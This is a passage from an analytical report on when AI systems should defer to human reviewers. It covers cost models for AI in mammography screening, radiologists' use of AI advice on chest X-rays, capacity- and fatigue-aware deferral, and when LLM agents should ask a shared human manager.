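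Liability can reverse that change. Courts might apply product liability law to an AI system, which can be stricter than the standard for doctors. If a machine's missed cancer costs more than a doctor's, human-only reading is the best option in the model over a wider range of accuracies, even when the machine misses fewer cancers. If litigation costs fall equally for both, the combined system compares better with both alternatives. The AI can clear more women because each miss costs less, and the radiologist's fee is easier to justify where the radiologist is very accurate.

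### Replacing one or both readers in the UK

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated women in the UK screening programme, which invites them every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. Two people read each mammogram. The researchers compared this with three alternatives, taking the AI's relative accuracy from a large Swedish trial.

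They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health or the equivalent in worse health, such as two years at half of full quality. UK guidance values a QALY at £20,000 for this kind of comparison. An arrangement's net monetary benefit, a form of net reward, is its QALYs times £20,000, minus its costs. The table shows the change per woman invited, compared with two human readers.

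| Arrangement | QALYs | Cost | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader plus AI | +0.00019 | −£31.07 | +£35 |
| Two readers plus AI | +0.00023 | +£72.79 | −£68 |
| AI only | +0.00009 | −£159.55 | +£161 |

Screening with two readers plus AI adds the most health, but the gain is about two hours of full health per woman over her lifetime. At the threshold of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), that gain is worth £4.60. The arrangement costs £317,423 for each QALY it adds, almost 16 times the threshold.

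AI-only gains about 47 minutes of full health, worth £1.80, so nearly all its advantage comes from the £160 saving. The health effect is uncertain and could be a loss of as much as 0.00077 QALYs. Even that loss would be worth only about £15, which explains why AI-only came out best in all the simulations at this threshold.

The result depends heavily on the price of human reading. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11 per reading, compared with £5.91 for the AI, including its licence, computing and oversight. Replacing two readings therefore saves about £44 per mammogram. In one-way tests, they raised the cost of the AI to as much as double, and AI-only reading was still the best option. They didn't report a similar test for the cost of a reader. Counting only the cost of reading, two human readings would cost the same as the AI if each cost about £3.

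### Cheap readings and expensive recalls

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a radiologist reading one mammogram at €2.7, based on a cost of €79 an hour and 29 readings in that time. The hospital in the study uses AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists read the riskiest 30%, and one reads the rest.

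Over a lifetime of screening for 1,000 women, this system needed 11,810 fewer human readings. That saved €20,703, almost exactly enough to cover the €20,840 AI licence. The model still predicted that the total cost would fall by €59,320, because doctors would find cancers earlier, when treatment is cheaper. It also predicted a gain of 10.8 QALYs.

Lyth and colleagues then varied the number of readers. Using two readers for only the riskiest 10% saved €5,394 compared with ordinary double reading. Using one reader plus AI for everyone saved €8,439. Letting the AI clear the lowest-risk 70% alone, with one reader for the rest, saved €29,376. This last option resembles the US combined system, but it gained only 5.2 QALYs. At €50,000 per QALY, the 5.6 QALYs it gives up are worth €280,000, far more than it saves on screening.

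The last scenario looks wrong. An outside company does the readings for €4.8 each, and the researchers report that screening with the AI system then costs €31,752 more than double reading. A higher fee should favour the AI system, which needs fewer human readings. The figures imply that the researchers applied the higher fee only to readings done alongside the AI system and kept the fee for double reading at €2.7. With the same fee for both, the AI system would save roughly €15,000.

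The main cost of AI-only screening in Singapore was false alarms. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) priced a mammogram at SGD 110 when read by two radiologists, SGD 97.50 when read by one radiologist and AI, and SGD 80 when read by AI alone. The table gives the study's totals for 10,000 women.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI only |
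|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed at screening | 144 | 131 | 85 |
| False alarms | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| Change in cost (SGD) | – | −316,000 | +1,350,000 |
| Change in QALYs | – | +15.9 | +72.0 |

Although AI-only had the cheapest readings, its total cost was the highest because it sent so many healthy women for tests. The prices imply a fee of SGD 17.50 per human reading. That fee would have to at least double before AI-only cost less overall than two radiologists.

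Goh and colleagues call one radiologist plus AI the most cost-effective arrangement, but by their own threshold of SGD 50,000 per QALY, AI alone is the better choice. Switching to AI alone costs about SGD 1.67 million more and gains 56 QALYs, or about SGD 29,700 per QALY. Their preference for keeping a radiologist is better supported by the anxiety and unnecessary biopsies that false alarms cause, and by doubts about whether patients would accept a fully automated decision.

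Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, counted time instead of money. In the Norwegian programme's records, a reading took 41 seconds on average, and half took 25 seconds or less. They assumed one minute per reading to be safe. At that rate, reading about 247,000 mammograms twice takes 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the working time of radiologists at the country's breast centres. Replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 person-years, or 4.5% of their time.

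A rise in recalls could use up this saving, because each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. The programme recalls 3.2% of women. If AI raised the rate to about 4.8%, the extra appointments would take as much time as the AI had saved.

People also spend time settling disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated this arrangement on 275,900 mammograms. The share that needed another person to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but human workload still fell by 30% to 45%, depending on the setting.

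### Why the studies disagree

The price of a human reading, compared with the price of the AI, differs greatly between the cost models.

| Country | One human reading | AI, per mammogram | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $167.04 | $5.96 to $42.59 | 4 to 28 |
| United Kingdom | £25.11 | £5.91 | 4.2 |
| Singapore | SGD 17.50 | SGD 5 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | €2.7 | €1.9 | 1.4 |

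Wages explain only part of this. Hill and Roadevin use a radiologist's salary of £113,962. Over the 1,260 working hours that Hovda and colleagues count as a year, that is about £90 an hour, so £25.11 would pay for almost 17 minutes. The UK figure allows for temporary staff and for settling disagreements, but these seem unlikely to turn a one-minute task into a 17-minute one. Lyth and colleagues compared their costs with those in an earlier British study and concluded that a British reading costs about as much as an outside reading in Sweden, which is €4.8, or roughly £4.20. At that price, replacing both readers would save about £2.40 in reading costs per mammogram, instead of £44.

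Pricing radiologists' time above their wage could still be right if radiologists are scarce. The UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, so time spent on mammograms may delay more urgent scans. But none of these models estimates the cost of that delay.

The predicted health gains differ even more. The Swedish system gains 0.0108 QALYs per woman, almost 60 times as much as one reader plus AI in the UK. Women in the Swedish model attend every screening, at two-year intervals from age 40 to 74, so a better reading method has more chances to help. Lyth and colleagues also assume that AI raises the detection rate from 0.51% to 0.61% of screenings, and that every extra cancer would otherwise have appeared between screenings, often at a later stage. In the UK simulation, one reader plus AI finds only about 5% more cancers at screening. If some of the extra cancers in Sweden would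 never have caused harm, finding them adds treatment costs without improving health.

The studies also compare different arrangements. The US model starts from one reader and the others from two, and a second reader usually adds less than the first. Neither Hill and Roadevin nor Goh and colleagues tested a combined system, in which the AI clears the easy cases and a person decides the rest. The UK finding that AI alone is best therefore doesn't contradict the US finding that a combined system is best. A combined system might have beaten AI alone in the UK, particularly if human readings cost £4 rather than £25.

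### What happens when radiologists see the AI's prediction

The mammography models take the accuracy of each arrangement from other studies. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment to measure this accuracy for chest X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients. Gao, Pang and colleagues reused part of the resulting data in their test at four human costs.

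The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI predicted the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. Every radiologist worked both with and without AI, and 68 of them read the same patients' X-rays both ways. In one version of the experiment, radiologists waited at least two weeks before rereading an X-ray so that they would not remember the earlier prediction. The researchers scored the answers against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

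The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions, but they became no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

On average, the gains in some cases cancel out the losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it was confidently negative and less accurate when it was uncertain. Someone who used the prediction correctly would not become less accurate in either case, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined it with their own assessment.

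They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, on a scale where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26. This mistake alone would make the AI less helpful than it could be, but not harmful.

The harm comes instead from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts this patient's chance at 60%. The AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, ends up at about 67%. But the AI's lower estimate already takes the same shadow into account, so the right response may be to go below 60%.

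Agarwal and colleagues used this explanation to predict where the AI would help. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' answer, coded as 0 or 1. In 25% of readings, they expected the radiologist to adjust in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the average error by 0.095. In 22.5%, they expected an adjustment in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, they could not make a firm prediction from the theory, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost zero.

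### Who should decide each X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave. For each level of the AI's prediction, they chose between the AI alone, an unassisted radiologist and an AI-assisted radiologist, to make this sum as small as possible:

m × (expected loss from wrong decisions) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

Here m is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. A missed diagnosis counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of about 0.5, the typical ratio implied by the radiologists' recommendations. The AI is free. A radiologist costs $10 per case, about what the researchers paid, with or without AI.

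They didn't know m, the cost of a missed diagnosis, so they tried values from $1 to $100,000. Changing m also changes C, the human cost in units of one missed diagnosis, which is 0.10 when m is $100 and 0.001 when m is $10,000.

For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to people grows to 51%, and most of those should go to radiologists who don't see the AI's prediction. At the point with the fewest costly errors, the system makes better decisions than unassisted radiologists and saves $4.90 of the $10 per case.

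This result would change if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. AI-assisted radiologists would then decide most cases when a missed diagnosis is expensive. Even at $10,000 per missed diagnosis, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases. Training radiologists to use the AI's predictions could therefore be valuable, although the experiment didn't test any training.

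In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues replace the flat $10 fee with a charge of $3.60 for each minute they expect a radiologist to spend, and the results are similar. The average case took 2.8 minutes, so the total charge is about the same either way. At $3.60 a minute, the $167 in the US mammography model would pay for 46 minutes of a radiologist's time.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each condition separately. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for an enlarged heart can also look for cloudy lungs, so the hospital saves the $10 only if the AI decides every condition on that X-ray. The share of X-rays that no radiologist needs to open could therefore be much smaller than the 49% of airspace decisions the AI would make. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would work as they did in the experiment. In practice, they might put in less effort after seeing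 the AI's advice, or expect more disease once they know that the AI is handling the easy cases.

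## One person, many requests for attention

So far, each human decision has had a fee that doesn't depend on how many others the router requests. The router can therefore send people any number of cases, provided that each one is worth the fee. But a real team can review only a limited number of cases a day.

### The price of attention

In the three-group example, deferring adds 0.30 right answers for each of the 100 hard cases and 0.10 for each of the 300 medium ones. Suppose the reviewers are on salary, so there is no fee per review, but they can handle only 250 cases. The router would defer all 400 hard and medium cases, which is 150 too many. The reviewers should instead get all 100 hard cases and 150 of the medium ones, which brings the total to 882 + 30 + 15 = 927 right answers.

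The price of attention is the fee that brings deferrals down to capacity, which is 0.10 here. The router defers 400 cases if the fee is lower and only 100 if it is higher. At exactly 0.10, deferring a medium case neither gains nor loses anything, so the router can defer 150 of them and handle the rest itself.

This plan gains 45, and no other plan can gain more. The improvement from each deferred case is the fee of 0.10 plus a remainder. With at most 250 deferrals, the fees total at most 25. Only the hard cases have a positive remainder, 0.20 each, and these remainders total at most 20.

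The price of attention is also the value of one more review. A 251st review would go to another medium case and add 0.10 right answers. If a right answer is worth $50 more than a wrong one, that review is worth $5, so overtime is worth paying for up to $5 per review.

If each review also costs 0.06 in wages, the threshold stays at 0.10, of which 0.06 is the wage and 0.04 reflects scarcity. Adding the wage to the full 0.10 would raise the threshold to 0.16 and leave 150 reviews unused.

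When some cases take longer than others, the router should rank them by improvement per minute. If a hard case took 6 minutes and a medium one took 1.5, the medium cases would come first, because they would improve results by 0.067 per minute and the hard ones by 0.05.

### When the workload varies

The right fee for attention changes with the number of cases, so a manager can't find it once and keep it. The table shows this with capacity held at 250 and the mix of cases unchanged.

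| Cases that day | Hard | Medium | Price of attention | Deferrals at a fixed fee of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 900 | 0.30 | 300 |

On the quiet day, the fixed fee leaves 200 reviews unused and lets through 15 errors that the reviewers had time to prevent. On the busy day, it sends them 50 more cases than they can review.

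In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) say that content platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts go to human reviewers. In the spring of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that compares two losses for each new post. The first is the expected loss from letting the software decide alone, added up over the time people will be viewing the post. The second is the delay a review would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post goes to review only if the first loss, multiplied by a weight, is larger than the second.

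The most doubtful posts aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. Suppose posts of one kind are equally likely to do harm of 0.1 or good of 0.1. Software that guesses loses an average of 0.05 per post. Posts of another kind do good of 2 in 90% of cases and harm of 8 in the other 10%. They are clearly worth keeping on average, but if the software keeps them all, the harmful ones do harm averaging 0.8 per post. Reviewing a post of the second kind therefore saves 16 times as much as reviewing one of the first.

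In the worst case, the shortfall of AI-only or human-only moderation grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the shortfall grows only with the square root of that time.

### The cost of joining a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact cost of adding a case to a queue. In its setting, a language model answers questions and a router can send any of them to experts. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of clearing one question in each round. The router should defer when the model's chance of error is greater than the review cost plus the future waiting cost that the question adds.

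At the end of a session, when no more questions will arrive, we can work out the threshold for deferring by hand. With an empty queue, a question waits about 1.9 rounds on average, which adds 0.06 to the fee, so the router should defer if the model's chance of being right is below 0.69. With four questions ahead, the wait is about 13.3 rounds, which adds 0.40 to the fee and lowers the threshold to 0.35. Earlier in the session the thresholds are lower still, because each question can also delay those that arrive after it.

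Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematical and medical questions. Rules that ignored the queue were competitive when experts answered immediately, but generally did much worse when questions had to wait.

The router also has to learn how accurate the language model is, and it sees the correct answer only for questions it defers. If a few lucky early answers make the model look reliable, the router stops deferring and no longer gets the answers that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. The model's own confidence can't replace those reviews. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers sampled from a small model agreed, they were right only 68% of the time.

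### Several reviewers with separate limits

With a team, there is also the question of who should take each case. Suppose a senior and a junior analyst can each take one more case today. The senior has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second. The junior has a 90% chance on the first and 60% on the second. If each case goes to the best analyst still free, the senior takes the first and the junior the second, for an expected 1.55 right answers. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.80.

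Putting a price on the senior's attention produces the better assignment. At any price between 0.05 and 0.30, the first case goes to the junior, because the senior would add only 0.05, and the second goes to the senior, who would add 0.30. But the right price depends on who is at work. If the junior is away, the alternative to the senior is the software, and the price may need to be quite different.

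This is the main objection that Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, raise against earlier methods that fix a fee for each expert during training. Their own method, DeCCaF, has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is positive.
2. A second model, trained on the whole team's past decisions, estimates the probability that each person would decide a given case correctly. It needs only one person's decision on each past case.
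3. A solver takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, together with the number that each person can handle. It then searches for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions.

The method applies the limits only in the last step, so a manager can change them every day without retraining anything. Alves and colleagues give more serious errors more weight in training.

The test of DeCCaF used applications to open bank accounts, which a generator had produced from anonymized real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each decided about a tenth of them. The main comparison method sends each case to whoever has the highest estimated accuracy and still has capacity. DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and was significantly better in five of six scenarios. In three of the six, the comparison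 method did no better than random assignment, which suggests that good estimates of individual skill are of limited use if the assignment does not plan for limited capacity.

The test doesn't show whether the analysts were worth paying, because about 90% of the flagged applications had to go to them and their time was treated as free. We can still estimate a break-even cost from the results. In one of the two scenarios with the main cost ratio, the cost of errors per 100 flagged applications was equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds with the classifier alone and 3.4 with DeCCaF. The 90 human reviews therefore saved the equivalent of 1.18 missed frauds, or about 0.013 per review. If a missed fraud costs $1,000, this arrangement beats the classifier alone only when a review costs less than about $13.

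Alves and colleagues also warn that the system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall, so an employer who judges staff by accuracy would penalize the analyst for being skilled. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply fresh training data. A later paper, *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), aims to train such systems with far fewer expert decisions.

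### When each review tires the reviewer

DeCCaF's limits assume that a person is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its method, FALCON, accuracy depends on how many cases the person has already decided in the session. It rises during a short warm-up, falls slowly, then falls quickly, and then levels off.

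Fatigue means that deferring a case to a person can make their later reviews less accurate. Suppose every review lowers the person's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points for the rest of the day. If 200 more cases will go to that person, one extra review now leads to 200 × 0.0005 = 0.10 fewer right answers later, on average. The last review of the day has no such effect, and a review during the warm-up improves later accuracy instead.

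FALCON learns its routing by trial and error in simulated sessions, with an upper and a lower limit on the number of deferrals. Whenever the router exceeds the upper limit, training raises a penalty on deferring, so the weight given to human attention is set automatically. A second penalty applies when the router defers too little.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant human accuracy. They trained each method on the fatigue pattern used in the test. The table shows accuracy at sorting small photographs into 100 classes, averaged over all deferral rates.

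| Human accuracy | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The advantage is small when people stay accurate and grows as they tire faster. All the people in these tests were simulated. One test used the pattern of decline from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of finding cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The researchers applied this pattern to images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. In the model, every case is equally tiring and people recover only between sessions.

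*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* makes no assumption about the shape of the decline. Its router receives the outcome of the person's most recent checked decision and learns from past sessions how accuracy tends to change. The router was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time in tests on photographs in 10 classes, with simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

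Most of this gain came from the usual daily pattern. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent decisions reduced it by at most 0.36 points. Feedback matters more when someone has an unusually bad day, but then the router has the same problem as in the queue model. It gets information about the person's performance only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect a recovery. The paper suggests deferring occasionally to check.

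The two approaches attribute the decline to different causes. In FALCON, it comes from the number of reviews, so holding back easy cases in the morning keeps the person fresh for hard ones later. In the drift experiments, accuracy depends only on the time, so a lighter morning does not improve accuracy later. Much of the evidence fits both explanations. In a study of 197 radiologists, for example, the share of healthy women whom they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, when they had presumably also read more images. An organisation could test which explanation fits its staff by varying how many cases people receive in the first hours of a shift.

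### AI agents that share one person

In all these systems, a deferred case waits for a person. AI agents that carry out longer tasks have other options. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a procurement manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent discovers that it has no figure for the longest acceptable delivery time. The figure may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

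In each period, the agent can search the records, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. Asking takes no time, so an agent can submit a question and work or search while it waits. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. The model has four costs.

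| Cost | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | w | Every period in which the task is unfinished |
| Search | c | Every search |
| Notification | κ | Every question submitted, even if the agent later withdraws it |
| Answering | η | Every question the person answers |

Earlier sections counted only something like the cost of answering. Counting the cost of notification separately matters because an agent that withdraws a question saves the person the time needed to answer but has already interrupted them.

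#### How long to keep searching

Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because the agent has missed it every time. The numerator is the probability that they fail and the next search succeeds.

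With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 0.15/0.70 = 0.21 after one failure and 0.075/0.55 = 0.14 after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records.

Now suppose the agent has finished its other work, has already asked, and finds the person unavailable. A successful search would save the answering cost η and an average wait of 1/a periods, each costing w. So another search is worthwhile if

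q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

With w = η = 1 and a = 0.5, a successful search saves 3. The table shows the expected saving from the next search, for comparison with a search cost of 0.1.

| Failed searches so far | Chance the next succeeds | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The agent should stop searching after five failures. This is the threshold for an agent that has already asked.

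A different threshold determines when to ask, because an agent that hasn't asked can still avoid the notification cost. If notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. At a cost of 3, it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, the agent searches past the point where an agent with a pending question would have given up.

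#### Why a busy agent should ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask a person sooner. Suppose a single search settles whether the answer is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Let w, κ and η all be 1, with a search cost of 0.1 and a person who is available half the time. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers 50% of the time. If it has one period of other work, it should ask at once. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent is working, and if not, the agent searches. Overall, the person then answers 75% of the time.

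The agent can do its other work while it waits for an answer, but not while it searches. The plan also depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If it can't, the agent with one period of work should search first, at an average total cost of 3.60. The option to withdraw lowers that cost to 3.55, because finishing sooner reduces it by 0.75 and searching less by 0.05, while extra notifications add 0.50 and extra answers add 0.25. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they interrupt people would choose the arrangement without withdrawal, even though its total cost is higher.

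#### Why ranking the questions one by one can fail

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and its chance of a successful search always puts the right question first when several are waiting for a person to answer. In their counterexample, the person is always available, one search settles whether the answer is in the records, and all fees are small.

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search succeeds |
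|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only agents A and B, the person answers one while the other searches, so the first period has the same cost in either order. If the person answers A first, B still needs an answer with probability 0.90, at a cost of 1.10, for an expected cost of 0.99. If the person answers B first, A still needs an answer with probability 0.25, at a cost of 4.10, for an expected cost of 1.025. Answering A first is therefore slightly better.

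C is now added, and only the person can resolve it. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting, and the expected cost after the first period is 2.04. If the person answers B first, probably only C will be left, because A's search usually succeeds, and the expected cost is 1.75. The person should now answer B first, though nothing about A or B has changed. No score calculated from each task alone can therefore rank A and B correctly in both situations.

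Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of sets. It changed the best first answer in only 0.8%, so a good score would usually pick the right question.

### Pricing attention in pairs

Calculating the best plan for all agents together is practical only for a few tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' *pairwise policy* needs exact solutions only for single tasks and pairs. It calculates how much sharing a person adds to each pair's expected cost by taking the lowest expected cost when the two tasks share a person and subtracting their costs when each has its own person.

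When only the person can resolve either of two tasks and neither task has other work left, the less urgent one waits an extra 1/a periods, where a is the fraction of periods in which the person is available. If the tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, this wait adds a delay cost of 1 × 2 = 2.

The policy estimates the total future cost by summing the cost of each task on its own and the added cost for each pair of tasks. Consider three such tasks with delay costs of 4, 2 and 1, and a person who is always available. Answering them in order of urgency gives a total delay cost of 4 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 11. The pairwise estimate is also 11, with 7 from the separate tasks and 2 + 1 + 1 from the pairs. When searches can still succeed, the estimate is approximate. In each period, the policy chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and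 estimated future cost.

The policy is provably optimal when at most two questions remain unresolved. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum. No such general guarantee covers three or more tasks when searching is still useful, so the evidence for that case comes from simulations.

Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

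Most of those savings don't come from accounting for how agents delay one another when they share a person's attention. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that plans well for each agent but ignores these delays. It averaged only 1.24% above the optimum, and the pairwise policy saved just 1.1% compared with it. Accounting for the delays matters more for larger groups. In a separate set of simulations, the saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

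The pairwise policy also needs good estimates of how often the person is available. When the estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy's average cost was 0.74% above the optimum, compared with 0.53% for the version that ignored sharing. In one set of tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 10.3% above the optimum.

#### A test with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out four purchases at a time. Each agent extracted suppliers' prices, calculated total costs, and looked for the delivery limit in packets of documents that also contained drafts and outdated versions. A script played the manager. The table gives the average total cost over ten sets of purchases in each setting.

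| Manager available | Search cost | Pairwise policy | Planning each agent separately | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows the effect of the price of attention most clearly. Each first search had a 24% chance of success. For an agent with a pending question and no other work, success would save 4 periods of waiting and an answering cost of 0.5, so the search was worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. Agents that planned separately therefore never searched. But if one other agent was waiting and only the manager could help it, a successful search would also save that agent 4 periods, making the search worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, above its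 cost. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set of purchases and cut questions from 4.0 to 3.0.

Its average saving in that setting was 11.2%, but this figure alone is weak evidence because the standard deviation across the ten sets was 27%. The model's prediction, from 5,000 simulated sets, was 9.4%. The agents made no mistakes in extracting prices, calculating costs, judging documents or choosing suppliers, so the cost differences come entirely from when they searched and asked.

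### If the person can be wrong

The scripted manager always gave the right answer, as Wang and colleagues assume in their model. Saketos and colleagues also treat human reviews as correct in their queue model, as do Lykouris and Weng in theirs. Chow's rule makes the same assumption.

Human error can make it worthwhile for agents to search longer. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time and each wrong answer costs 20 to correct, while a successful search is always correct. This adds an expected cost of 2 to every human answer. In the earlier example, the expected saving from searching again after five failures rises from 0.07 to 0.11, so the agent should search a sixth time before giving up. If people also make more mistakes when questions pile up, each new question makes other answers less accurate as well as later, so the price of attention should be higher than in any of these queue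 models.

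## When the human must spend effort to become informed

People decide how hard to look at a case. A moderator can watch a whole video or only the first ten seconds. So far, this report has treated a person's accuracy as depending on the case, and sometimes on fatigue, but not on the person's own choices. The moderator has to make the effort to look properly, while most of the benefit goes to somebody else. The expected reward from a human decision, H(x), therefore depends on the deferral rule, the AI's advice and how the organisation pays its staff. An estimate of H(x) made under one arrangement may be wrong under another.

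### Who gets the final say

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI. At first, nobody can tell the available projects apart. The employer's preferred project is worth B to the employer and βb to the employee. The employee's preferred project is worth αB to the employer and b to the employee. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean that their interests are closer. Another option is so bad that doing nothing, which is worth zero, is better than picking blindly.

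The model has four steps:

1. The employer gives the final say to the employee or the AI.
2. The employee chooses an effort e, at a personal cost g(e), and learns what every project pays with probability e.
3. The side without the final say reports what it knows. The AI learns the payoffs with probability E, at no extra cost, and recommends the employer's favourite.
4. The side with the final say picks a project.

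An employee who has the final say and has learned the payoffs picks their own favourite. An employee who has learned nothing follows the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The expected payoffs are

employer: eαB + (1 − e)EB

employee: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has learned nothing. The payoffs are then

employer: EB + (1 − E)eαB

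employee: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

A little more effort is worth (1 − Eβ)b to an employee with the final say and (1 − E)b to one without it. Since β is at most 1, having the final say never weakens the incentive to learn and usually strengthens it. A better AI weakens the incentive in both cases.

Suppose B and b are 1, α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and the cost of effort is e²/2. The employee's effort is then 1 − 0.5E if the employee has the final say and 1 − E otherwise.

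| AI's chance of learning the payoffs, E | Effort if the employee decides | Employer's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

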